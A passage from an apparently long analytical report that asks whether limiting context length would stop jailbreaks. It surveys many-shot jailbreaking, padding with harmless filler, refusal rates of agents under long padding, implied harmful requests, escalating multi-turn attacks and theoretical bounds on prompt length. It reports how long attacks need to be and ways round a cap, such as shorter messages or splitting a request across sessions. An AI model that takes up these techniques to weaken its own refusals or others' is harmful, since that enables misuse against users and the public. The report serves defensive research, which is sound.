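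The most recent success rate is lower still, at zero. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) used many-shot jailbreaking as a baseline for comparing other attacks. It failed on all 50 harmful requests in a test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025. With a sample that small, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Nobody appears to have published a many-shot test on the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, but the companies do report broader results. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as much more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", meaning longer runs of work or conversation. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks aimed at getting help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%.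 Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before 5.2.

None of those results shows how refusals change with the number of examples. If many-shot jailbreaking now almost never works at any length, a cap would limit how much text users can submit and prevent very few attacks. If it fails at 256 shots but works at 3,000, which would fit in a window of a million tokens, a cap could still be useful. To find out, a company would need to test the same requests with increasing numbers of shots, up to the full window, and publish the success rate at each length.

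## Whether length alone weakens refusals

The 2024 measurements did not settle whether many-shot jailbreaking works because of its harmful examples, as Anthropic's results suggested, or because of its length. If length is the cause, a hundred pages of cooking recipes would help an attacker as much as a hundred pages of harmful answers.

A filter that detects harmful content could stop an attack that depends on harmful examples. If length alone weakens refusals, however, the filter would miss a prompt padded with harmless text such as recipes, and limiting the context window would be the obvious remedy. Ordinary users would also have more reason to worry, because a model could become less careful partway through any long task.

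### Harmless and meaningless filler

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested three families of 2024 models (Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5) on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They discarded any question that models would answer without an attack, which left 50 clearly harmful requests. They ran each test five times, with the examples in a different order each time, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. Most of the tests opened with a jailbreak-style instruction telling the model to play an unrestricted role.

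To separate length from the number of examples, the team prepared long examples of roughly 1,000 tokens, medium ones of 256 and short ones of 64. Qwen2.5 7B answered 92% of the harmful requests after 128 long examples, which filled the 128,000-token window. It answered 4% after 128 medium examples (about 32,000 tokens) and 2% after 128 short ones (about 8,000 tokens). When there were enough medium examples to fill the window, the rate was 87%, and with enough short ones it was 64%. For this model, length mattered more than the number of examples.

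A longer set of harmful examples also contains more harmful text. To test length alone, Kim and colleagues replaced the examples with harmless questions and answers, Paul Graham's essays, and mock Latin placeholder text. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 70B answered. With the role-play instruction and no filler, it answered about 3%.

| Filler | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
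|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 85% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 90% | 45% | 1% | 0% | 33% |
| Essays | 21% | 91% | 47% | 17% | 15% |
| Mock Latin prose | 47% | 56% | 28% | 29% | 95% |

These results show that harmless examples can also weaken refusals. At most lengths, they weakened refusals more than harmful examples did, probably because Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking. Kim and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was better at resisting harmful examples after its assistant training than before, but worse at resisting harmless ones.

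The table also doesn't support the idea that only length matters. If that were true, the four figures in each column would be about the same, but at 8,000 tokens they range from 2% to 91%. Other models showed different patterns. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 7B answered 71% of requests after harmless questions and answers and 68% after essays, but only 18% after mock Latin prose. Llama 3.1 8B stayed at or below about 5% at that length with all four fillers. Kim and colleagues call context length "the primary factor determining attack effectiveness", which is too strong for results this uneven.

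Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, also found that the content of harmless filler matters. Random text had much less effect on Llama 3.1 8B than text related to the request. On Mistral 7B, the attack's success rate fell slightly as the prompt grew, from 58% to 54.5%.

In their 2025 filler tests, Kim and colleagues always combined harmless filler with a jailbreak-style instruction, so the results show that extra text can help a jailbreak, but not that it is enough to cause one. This also limits what the results mean for filters. Paul Graham's essays contain nothing for a filter to flag, but the harmful request and the jailbreak instruction are still in the prompt, where a filter could in principle detect them. In practice, guard models, which read prompts to flag unsafe ones, can miss unsafe text in long inputs, and *LongGuard* (2026) attributes most of this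 drop in detection to dilution by harmless text.

### A weak point in short prompts

When Kim and colleagues used harmful examples with a jailbreak-style instruction, the success rate tended to peak at around 512 to 1,024 tokens and then decline, and in some models it rebounded near the maximum length. With essays, the first peak came later, between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens in most models.

The early peak is a serious problem for a context limit. With the most aggressive of the three instructions in the study, Llama 3.1 70B answered 87% of the harmful requests with no examples, 91% with two, and 2% with 32, or about 8,000 tokens. A cap of 4,000 tokens would still have allowed this attack at its strongest. Perhaps the instruction has less influence when more text separates it from the request.

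The curve depends on the instruction. With a plain instruction to be a helpful chatbot, the early peak disappeared and only the rebound remained:

| Model | About 64,000 tokens | About 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% |

For the first two models, a cap of 64,000 tokens would have prevented most of the harmful answers while giving up half as much context as a much tighter cap. This is the strongest case for a limit in the study. However, the filler consisted of harmful examples, so a content filter might also have prevented those answers. The rebound also came at the end of the window, where models often become unreliable. A model with a million-token window might rebound near a million tokens, or not at all, and Kim and colleagues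 could not test that.

The one commercial model tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, behaved differently and was safer with a very long harmless text than with a short one. With its safety filters switched off, it answered 16% of the requests when the prompt contained no essays, 49% at its peak and under 1% at the longest length tested.

The study also gives a reason to be careful with the power law from Anthropic's 2024 experiments. As Kim and colleagues added harmful examples to Llama 3.1 8B's prompt, the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers fell steadily, but the attack success rate stayed near zero at most lengths.

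### Agents with padded instructions

An agent's context window fills with tool results and notes as it works, so if length alone weakened refusals, agents would be among the first affected. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks, such as fraud and disinformation, that an agent carries out with simulated tools. Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart. The researchers added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to the prompt and measured how often each agent refused and how much of the task it completed. They used no jailbreak instruction, which makes this a cleaner test of length than the filler experiments on Llama and Qwen.

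With random tokens as padding, the four models changed in four different ways:

- GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens.
- Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. The paper's abstract gives the final figure as about 10%, but its results section describes a fall by half, to around 40%.
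- GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested, up to 150,000 tokens.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding, then more often as it approached its maximum length.

A change in refusal rate doesn't by itself show that an agent has become safer or more dangerous, because its ability to complete tasks can also decline as the context grows. As GPT-4.1-nano refused more harmful tasks, its score on harmless tasks dropped from 80% to 40%, so its performance was declining generally. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmful tasks fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000. An agent that has stopped refusing but can no longer use its tools is of little help to an attacker.

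Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, and they question whether the refusal rate is a useful safety measure on its own. A model may decline a task because it can't find the instructions. The timing of a refusal also matters, because an agent that has begun using its tools may already have gathered private information. A small share of the refusals came this late, and that share grew with longer padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

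GPT-4.1-nano completed harmful tasks best with padding of unrelated fiction, followed by Wikipedia articles and textbooks on related subjects, then random tokens, and worst with descriptions of other tasks. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance declined faster when the padding came after the task than before it. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that padding after the task makes the model retrieve its instructions from much earlier in the prompt.

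These tests may not reflect real use, since agents rarely read 200,000 random tokens. The researchers also reached three of the four models through an outside service that may have added filters. They used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so harder tasks might fail at shorter lengths. Still, each model showed a different pattern of refusals as length increased, which suggests that length has no consistent effect on them.

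### Requests the model has to infer

In a long document, a harmful purpose may be spread across several passages, which a model may have to connect before it can tell what the user wants. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, measured how much this matters by holding the length fixed and changing how much the model had to infer. They took 100 harmful requests and either stated each one outright or left the model to piece it together from separate statements. They tested 15 models with no filler and with 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of text from old books.

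The table gives the share of responses that did not fulfil the harmful request, so higher figures are safer. The figures for implied requests are averaged over three difficulty levels.

| Model | Stated, no filler | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Implied, no filler | Implied, 16,000 tokens | Implied, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 60% | 52% |
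| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100% | 98% | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 100% | 100% | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 5% | 6% |
| Average of all 15 | 100% | 95% | 55% | 43% | 42% |

The columns for stated requests are the closest to a test of length alone, because the filler was harmless, there was no jailbreak instruction, and the model didn't have to infer the request. Adding 64,000 tokens reduced the average by only five percentage points, and much of that came from Gemini 3 Flash. At the same length, having to infer the request reduced it by 53 points. Length did make implied requests more dangerous on average, but nearly all of the extra loss had happened by 16,000 tokens, so a cap between 16,000 and 64,000 would have changed very little.

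To check whether the models had failed to understand the implied requests, Fu and colleagues prepared harmless requests in the same way. GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, pieced together at least 95% of them correctly at every length. When the requests were harmful and of the hardest kind, only 40% of its responses at 64,000 tokens were safe. The model could evidently work out what the user was asking for, but often didn't treat it as something to refuse.

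The same check casts some doubt on the high scores for stated requests. When a harmless request was stated outright in 64,000 tokens of text, GPT-oss-20b identified it only 75% of the time, so some of its safe responses to harmful requests may have come from overlooking the request. The scoring was also lenient. A response counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest of five harm scores, so a partly useful answer to a harmful request would have counted as safe.

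The effect of length also depends on how much the model reasons before it answers. Fu and colleagues ran GPT-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort. With no filler, its responses to implied requests were safe 72% of the time at low effort and 92% at high effort. At 64,000 tokens the figures were 12% and 63%, so high effort, which uses more computing, made a safe response about five times as likely. Many of the low-effort failures appear to happen because the model does not recognise the harm. In a related test on GPT-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens, the share of responses that completed the request without recognising it as harmful fell from 73% at low effort to 13% at high effort.

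### Does attention thin out?

*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) offers a mechanism by which length alone could weaken refusals. Before producing each new token, a model computes a score for every earlier token and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 100%. The share for a token x is:

attention to x = exp(s_x) / (sum of exp(s) over all earlier tokens)

Here s is a token's score. Each extra token adds to the denominator, so if the scores stay the same, the safety instructions' share shrinks. Many models encode position in a way that tends to give distant tokens lower scores, which also reduces the numerator.

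If 200 tokens of safety instructions have the same attention scores as every other token, they receive 10% of the attention in a 2,000-token text and 0.2% in a 100,000-token text. The paper calls this dilution "a structural inevitability" in models that encode position this way.

That conclusion depends on the scores. Because the formula uses exponentials, the instructions could keep their 10% share in the longer text if their scores were about 4 points above the rest (e⁴ is about 55). Training can teach a model to score important text highly, and something like this must happen when Claude Sonnet 4.5 responds safely to every stated request at 64,000 tokens. Dilution would also produce a smooth decline, which doesn't match the peaks and rebounds in Llama 3.1 70B's results. The paper's main concern is that a model's own long reasoning will crowd out its safety instructions, but more reasoning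 made GPT-oss-120b considerably safer. Dilution may well contribute to the problem, but it can't fully explain it.

### Long conversations and better benchmarks

A long conversation differs from a long prompt because the user can react to each reply. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had one copy of a model play a persistent user with a harmful goal while another copy played the assistant. They tested three models with downloadable weights on two harmful requests. The first reply was safe in 85% to 100% of cases. That fell to 38% to 61% by the sixth reply and 15% to 44% by the fifty-first.

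Between two-thirds and three-quarters of each decline had happened by the sixth reply, so a cap of 20 exchanges would have come too late to prevent most of it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of length from that of pressure, because the simulated user kept pushing throughout. Salmani and Lewis argue that the history of the conversation matters in its own right, since the assistant's replies became less safe even as the user's messages became milder. But a mild message such as "please continue" can still pursue a harmful goal. A comparison with equally long conversations on harmless subjects, followed by the same harmful request, would better test whether length alone weakens refusals.

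Safety benchmarks for long inputs are beginning to separate the possible causes of failure. *LongSafety* (2024) introduced *LongSafetyBench*, a set of ten multiple-choice tasks whose wrong answers were meant to reveal different weaknesses, such as missing the key information or failing to see that it was dangerous. The benchmark tested every model at a limit of 32,000 tokens and removed text from the middle of longer samples, so its scores can't show how safety changes with length. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, distinguishes unnecessary refusals from justified ones and checks separately whether the agent did anything unsafe. Researchers could use that distinction to tell whether a rise in refusals like GPT-4.1-nano's reflects more caution or more confusion.

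### Why a single safe length is hard to find

The first premise of the case for a limit is that attacks grow stronger as prompts grow longer. This is true only under certain conditions. On some models, it is true of attacks that use harmful examples. It is also true when a model has to infer the request, at least up to 16,000 tokens. It is mostly false when a harmful request is stated plainly among harmless text. Length seems to worsen an existing weakness more often than it creates a new one.

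A safe context length would therefore depend on the attack. On Llama 3.1 70B, a cap of 64,000 tokens would nearly eliminate the many-shot attack under a plain instruction but do nothing about the combination of essays and a role-play instruction, which works best at about 8,000 tokens. A cap low enough to exclude that combination would still allow the jailbreak that succeeds with no filler. The safe length would also depend on the model, and even on the reasoning effort an operator chooses.

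Published tests don't yet show whether filling the last several hundred thousand tokens of a leading model's context window weakens its refusals. Of the studies that varied length, only the one on agents went past 128,000 tokens, and it tested only one model, GPT-4.1-nano, beyond 200,000. With 800,000 tokens of padding, that model refused less often than it had at 200,000, and its ability to complete tasks had fallen further.

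## How short a limit would have to be

A context limit does not block any attack that fits within it, so the second premise in the case for a limit is that prompts short enough to fit are safe enough. A mathematical argument from 2023 gives reason to doubt this, as do most measurements since then.

### A model as a mixture

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) examines how long a prompt must be to bring out behaviour that safety training has made rare. The paper scores every sentence from −1 to +1 for a behaviour such as politeness, and rates a model by the average score of the next sentence it would write.

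They then describe the model as a mixture of two components. The ill-behaved component produces text like an abusive forum post, and the well-behaved one produces text like a courteous letter. The probability that the model gives to any text is a weighted sum:

P(text) = α · P₋(text) + (1 − α) · P₊(text)

- P₋ is the text's probability under the ill-behaved component, and P₊ is its probability under the well-behaved one.
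- α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model reads a prompt. It has nothing to do with the α in the power law for many-shot jailbreaking.

Safety training makes α very small, so without a prompt the model almost always behaves well. But a page of insults is far more probable under the ill-behaved component, so after one, the model will continue mostly as that component would. As in the Bayesian account of many-shot jailbreaking, the prompt raises the odds of the ill-behaved component, but here each sentence, rather than each example, multiplies them, by a factor of e^β. If α is one in a million and β is 5, the ill-behaved component has a weight of about 2% after two sentences and 77% after three.

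### A length that is always enough

Wolf and colleagues prove that if α is above zero, however small, some prompt will push the model's average score below γ + ε. Here γ is a negative number that the ill-behaved component's score never exceeds, whatever the prompt, and ε is any margin the attacker chooses. The two components must also differ by at least β, on average, with every new sentence. The length of the prompt, in sentences, is:

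length = (1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

If better safety training cuts α to a tenth, ln(1/α) grows by ln 10. The prompt therefore gets longer by ln 10 / β, or about 2.3/β sentences. For the Llama models in their tests, Wolf and colleagues put ln(1/α) between 18 and 30, which means an α between about one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. They put β between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives these lengths:

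| β | Length if ln(1/α) = 18 | Length if ln(1/α) = 30 | Added length if α falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 sentences | 6.7 sentences | 0.46 sentences |
| 20 | 1.1 sentences | 1.7 sentences | 0.12 sentences |

A 20-word sentence is about 27 tokens, so even the longest of these prompts is under 200 tokens. With β at 5, α would have to be about 1 in 10³²⁰ for the length to reach 4,000 tokens. No realistic amount of safety training would achieve that if β stayed the same.

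Two common safeguards also increase the prompt length an attack needs. Each sentence of well-behaved text in the system prompt adds roughly 1.5 to 3 sentences, plus an allowance for chance. Generating 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds ln 100 / β, which is less than one sentence.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from 2023. Nobody can separate a real model into its two components, so they trained a copy to show the unwanted behaviour and used its text as the prompt. The original model showed the behaviour after about three sentences of this text, close to the length they had estimated from the fitted curve. An added system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. However, the team tested for disagreeable and anti-immigration statements, which are much easier to elicit than instructions for a weapon.

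In the same tests, β was about five times as large for the chat model as for the version without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that the training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

### Many short messages

A cap on the newest message would not help much either, because a further theorem covers conversations in which every message is short. The model's refusals become part of the context and favour the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to write more in total than in a single prompt. But no message needs to be longer than:

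(β′/β) · |a| + (σ/β) · √(n|a|/δ) + (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / (nβ) + 1

- |a| is the length of the model's reply, in sentences.
- n is the number of exchanges.
- β′ is the most that a sentence of a well-behaved reply favours the well-behaved component, on average.
- σ measures how much that effect varies.
- δ is the chance that the attack fails.

Suppose the model refuses ten times, using two sentences each time. Wolf and colleagues measured β = 20, β′ = 30 and σ/β = 0.35 on Llama 2 13B. With those values, and with ln(1/α) set to 30 and δ and ε both set to 0.1, each of the attacker's messages needs about nine sentences, or 250 tokens. The whole conversation takes about 3,000 tokens, which fits under a cap of 4,000. Capping the number of turns doesn't rule out the attack either, because the formula gives a smaller total length for fewer exchanges.

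### What the theorems leave open

The mixture is a safe assumption, because you can write any probability distribution as a weighted sum of two others. The assumption about β is much stronger, because it requires the hundredth abusive sentence to shift the odds as much as the first. In practice, the hundredth may add little that the model hasn't already picked up from the earlier ones. If β shrinks as the prompt grows, the attack needs more text.

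Anthropic's 2024 results suggest that the lengths for Llama 2 don't apply to serious harms. Claude 2.0 answered few harmful requests until the prompt contained dozens of examples, which are thousands of tokens long in total. Either β was far smaller for those requests, or the examples were much weaker than the ideal prompt in the proof.

The theorems also concern only the next sentence, and a model that starts a harmful answer may still fail to give usable instructions. Wolf and colleagues suggest scoring paragraphs instead, but that would change the values of α and β. The theorems apply to the model alone, so a separate guard model that reads its answers could still block the harmful ones.

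A real attacker doesn't have the ill-behaved component that the proof uses to build its prompt, but can use another model instead. The trained copy of Llama 2 was a good enough substitute, and Anthropic's researchers likewise generated their harmful examples with a model that had never had harmlessness training.

The main problem with using the formula to set a context limit is that it gives a length at which a successful prompt must exist, but shorter ones may exist too. Wolf and colleagues write that limited prompt lengths "may serve as guardrails in theory", because a better-aligned model needs a longer prompt. However, they don't prove that no shorter prompt works, which they would need to do to support a particular cap. The theory is a reason to distrust short prompts in general, but only measurements can show how much a given cap would stop.

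### Many-shot attacks in small windows

In two small models, Chen and colleagues found that 16 harmful examples moved a request to the harmless side of their activation map. At 270 tokens each, those examples would take up about 4,300 tokens. Slightly shorter examples would fit under a cap of 4,000.

A shift in a model's activations is weaker evidence that an attack works than a harmful answer is. Chen and colleagues show that a short prompt can change how a small model represents a request, but they report success rates only for 32 examples or more. Claude 2.0 answered at most 6% of requests in any category after 16 examples. An attack with 16 examples is therefore plausible on small models but not proven.

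Combining attacks also shortens the prompt needed. An existing jailbreak based on wording was the addition that helped at every prompt length in Anthropic's tests. It lowers C in the formula for n*. On HarmBench, using examples from the same category as the request raised the success rate, especially when there were few examples.

Anthropic tried a second combination, adding a string of characters that a computer search had optimised to produce compliance. The string made harmful answers far more likely in prompts with no examples, but had a much smaller effect in longer prompts. A cap would therefore still allow the short prompts in which this attack is strongest. Finding such a string requires access to a model's internals, so the risk is clearest for models with downloadable weights.

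The space an attack needs depends heavily on how long its example answers are. About 128 yes/no examples worked on Llama 2 70B and fitted into 4,096 tokens, so they averaged at most 32 tokens each. Anthropic's sample insults are a sentence or two long, so the eight or so examples that usually got Claude 2.0 to insult users probably fit in 500 tokens. A cap of 4,000 tokens is most useful against attacks that need long, detailed examples, as many of the more serious ones do.

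### Short conversations and single messages

In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2025) use the name Crescendo for gradual escalation, in which a user moves from innocent questions towards a harmful one. Microsoft says this usually takes fewer than ten exchanges. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used four reasoning models as attackers, which planned and held conversations of up to ten exchanges with nine target models.

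Their headline success rate of 97% means that 68 of the 70 harmful requests drew a fully harmful answer in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Success rates against individual targets ranged from 90% for DeepSeek-V3 to under 3% for Claude 4 Sonnet, with GPT-4o at 61%. When the researchers put the same requests to the targets directly, none gave fully harmful answers to more than about 4%. Ten exchanges were therefore enough to defeat several, but not all, of these models, which nearly always resisted direct requests.

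Hagendorff and colleagues report that the attackers' messages averaged 532 tokens when they used technical jargon. If every message and reply were that long, ten exchanges would use about 10,600 tokens. A 4,000-token cap on the whole conversation would interrupt the fourth exchange, while a 32,000-token cap would have no effect. An attacker who knew about the lower cap could write shorter messages.

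On newer models, these conversations appear to be a bigger threat than many-shot prompts. Chen and colleagues compared the two using the same requests and judge, with 32 examples in the many-shot prompts. X-Teaming is another automated attack that works through conversation.

| Model | Many-shot | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 10% | 46% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 11% | 57% | 36% |

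Training against single-message attacks doesn't necessarily protect a model in conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports tests on a model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts harmful processing inside the model. Earlier single-message attacks had succeeded 3.8% of the time on average, but 54.2% of automated multi-turn Crescendo attacks succeeded within ten exchanges. The second figure is less certain, because the automated scores sometimes differed from the researchers' own judgements of success.

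A token cap might still help if these conversations worked by accumulating text. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested this by comparing attacks with matched increases in context length and number of queries. Success depended more on how deliberately the attacker spread the harmful purpose across the conversation than on either. Their experiments covered only attacks within a single conversation. For requests split across separate sessions, they argue from the structure of the attack that a defender would have to link the sessions to see the purpose.

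Evidence from 2026 models points to even shorter attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) includes an automated method that refines its attack in steps. The first step produced 247 of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. The most effective attack on Fable 5.1 used no refinement. In *ADVERSA* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers in two of five conversations, both times in the first round. Five conversations are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a long build-up isn't always necessary.

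### Which attacks a cap would stop

In the table, the cap applies to the whole request, including earlier turns. Success rates below 5% are left out, and the token counts for examples and sentences are estimates. The table compares attacks only by length because published success rates come from studies with different requests, turn limits, judges and stopping rules, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out. Two rows come from Kim and colleagues' tests, including the role-play attack with its weak point at 512 to 1,024 tokens.

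| Attack and target | Source | Shortest reported success | Stopped at 4,000? | Stopped at 32,000? | Stopped at 200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from an ill-behaved copy, Llama 2 13B | Wolf and colleagues | About 3 sentences (80 tokens) | No | No | No |
| Attack without refinement, Claude Fable 5.1 | *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* | One attempt, length not given | Probably not | No | No |
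| Role-play instruction, Llama 3.1 70B | Kim and colleagues | No examples needed | No | No | No |
| Many-shot insults, Claude 2.0 | Anthropic | About 8 examples (500 tokens) | No | No | No |
| Many-shot yes/no opinions, Llama 2 70B | Anthropic | Within 4,096 tokens | Barely affected | No | No |
| Many-shot harmful requests, Claude 2.0 | Anthropic | 16 examples (4,300 tokens) | Almost entirely | Partly | No |
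| Many-shot with a plain instruction, Qwen2.5 7B | Kim and colleagues | About 64,000 tokens | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradual escalation, several models | Microsoft | Usually under 10 exchanges | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Automated attacker, nine models | Hagendorff and colleagues | Up to 10 exchanges | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Request split over sessions | Li and colleagues | One short session per part | No | No | No |

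A cap of 4,000 tokens would have prevented nearly all the serious many-shot answers from Claude 2.0, which would help a product that needs no more context than that. But a provider would need a cap below about 80 tokens, or 60 words, to exclude every attack in the table. Many ordinary questions are longer than that, and even that cap would not stop someone from splitting a request across sessions.

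## What a model loses when its context is shortened

A context limit removes harmless text along with attacks. The fourth premise in the case for a limit is that users can tolerate the resulting loss of capability. That loss varies widely between tasks. Performance on some tasks stops improving after four examples, while a coding agent may use 100,000 tokens of context before it finishes a repair.

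### Harmless tasks improve along the same kind of curve

In 2024 Anthropic's researchers suspected that many-shot jailbreaking was ordinary in-context learning applied to harmful material. To check, they measured how extra examples affected six harmless tasks. They used the base model behind Claude 2.0, which had been through only the first stage of training. The tasks were:

- LogiQA: problems in logical reasoning
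- TruthfulQA: questions that tempt people into common misconceptions
- Winogrande: sentences in which the model must work out what a pronoun refers to
- TriviaQA: general knowledge
- CommonsenseQA: everyday common sense
- CREAK: true or false claims about people and things

On all six, the negative log-likelihood of the expected answer fell along a power law as the number of examples grew, just as it does for harmful answers. The formula for the attack therefore also shows what a limit costs a harmless task. If K is zero, halving the number of examples gives:

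C · (n/2)^(−α) = 2^α · C · n^(−α)

The harmless task's negative log-likelihood is multiplied by 2^α, a 23% increase if α is 0.3. A limit hurts the attacker more than the honest user only if the attack has a higher α, or if the honest user starts from a better position.

Honest users probably start with a lower C, because safety training raises C for harmful answers and there is no reason to expect it to do so for trivia. The table extends the earlier illustration, with C = 2 for the attack and C = 1 for a harmless task. Both use α = 0.3, K = 0 and 270 tokens per example.

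| Cap in tokens | Probability of the harmful answer | Probability of the right answer to a harmless question |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40% | 64% |
| 16,000 | 56% | 75% |
| 32,000 | 62% | 79% |
| 1,000,000 | 84% | 92% |

Cutting the context window from a million tokens to 4,000 lowers the attack's success rate by 44 percentage points and performance on the harmless task by 28. Every cap that makes the attack less successful also lowers performance on the harmless task.

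### Is it the same mechanism?

Anthropic's researchers hypothesise that models learn from harmful and harmless examples through the same mechanism, and call the matching curves "some evidence" for this. If the same parts of the network handle both kinds of learning, a developer who suppresses one will probably damage the other. The researchers' simplified model of in-context learning makes the hypothesis plausible, because averaging examples works the same way whether they pair fruit with colours or harmful questions with answers.

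But many unrelated processes follow power laws, so a similar shape is weak evidence. The two kinds of learning also differ in some ways. In an older family of Anthropic's models, a formula that used the same learning speed for every model size fitted two harmless tests but not the psychopathy questions.

Another difference may be which examples matter. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) removed either the 10% of examples most similar to the final question or the 10% least similar. In classification tasks, such as assigning a message to a category, removing the similar examples hurt performance much more. In mathematics and summarisation, the choice made little difference. Models seem to classify messages largely by looking up near matches. Many-shot jailbreaking often works better with matching examples too, but it doesn't always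 need them.

A context limit removes harmful and harmless examples alike, so whether both work through the same mechanism matters less for it than for other defences. A shared mechanism would mainly be a problem for anyone hoping to replace the limit with a more selective defence inside the model.

### What hundreds of examples add

Sorting tasks with many categories gain the most from extra examples in the prompt. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of Llama 2 7B on five such tasks, with 250 test questions each. For a version with an 80,000-token window, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points. The examples averaged about 23 tokens, so 1,000 took up roughly 23,000 tokens. The original Llama 2's 4,096-token window could hold only about 175 examples.

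The table compares the best accuracy of the two versions with randomly chosen examples.

| Task | Categories | 4,096-token window | 80,000-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question, broad | 6 | 82% | 90% |
| Type of question, detailed | 50 | 61% | 77% |
| Requests to a digital assistant | 68 | 77% | 88% |
| Bank customers' messages | 77 | 56% | 88% |
| Requests on mixed subjects | 151 | 61% | 89% |

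The smaller window fits only about two examples of each kind of bank message, and about one for each of the 151 categories in the last row. Some of the difference may come from the extra training that lengthened the window, so the table probably overstates the effect of length a little.

Stronger models needed fewer examples. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024, between 50 and 3,000 examples of the 151-category task. Accuracy rose at first but soon levelled off. Part of the gain came from learning which category names were allowed, which a list might have taught in far fewer tokens.

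Examples still help when they contain something the model never learned in training. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (Lu, Jhajj and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on translation between English and ten languages with little text online, including Efik, Ladin and Mauritian Creole. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, translating from English. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with a human translation.

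| Random examples | Average of ten languages | Oro | Mauritian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 58.3 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 31.6 | 59.7 |
| 250 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 60.1 |
| 1,000 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 60.8 |

Halving the number of examples lowered the translation score by about one point on average. The drop was more than two and a half points for Oro, a Nigerian language, but only about a third of a point for Mauritian Creole, so a context limit would affect translation into Oro much more. Well-chosen examples reduce the need for a long context, since 50 selected for their similarity to the sentence being translated did about as well as 250 random ones.

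A long window can also hold worked solutions, which take up much more of it. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models examples that included every step of the reasoning. Qwen3 14B, a model that reasons before it answers, solved 66% of geometry problems with 16 examples and 73% with 128. Models that don't reason before answering became unstable, and often got worse, as the number of examples increased.

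A worked geometry example can be about 30 times as long as one of the bank messages. If a bank message takes 24 tokens, 128 geometry examples of that length take about 92,000. A cap of 32,000 tokens would fit around 44 of them, compared with more than 1,300 bank messages. A token limit therefore restricts users who teach a model a method much more than those who teach it a set of labels.

### Tasks that stop improving early

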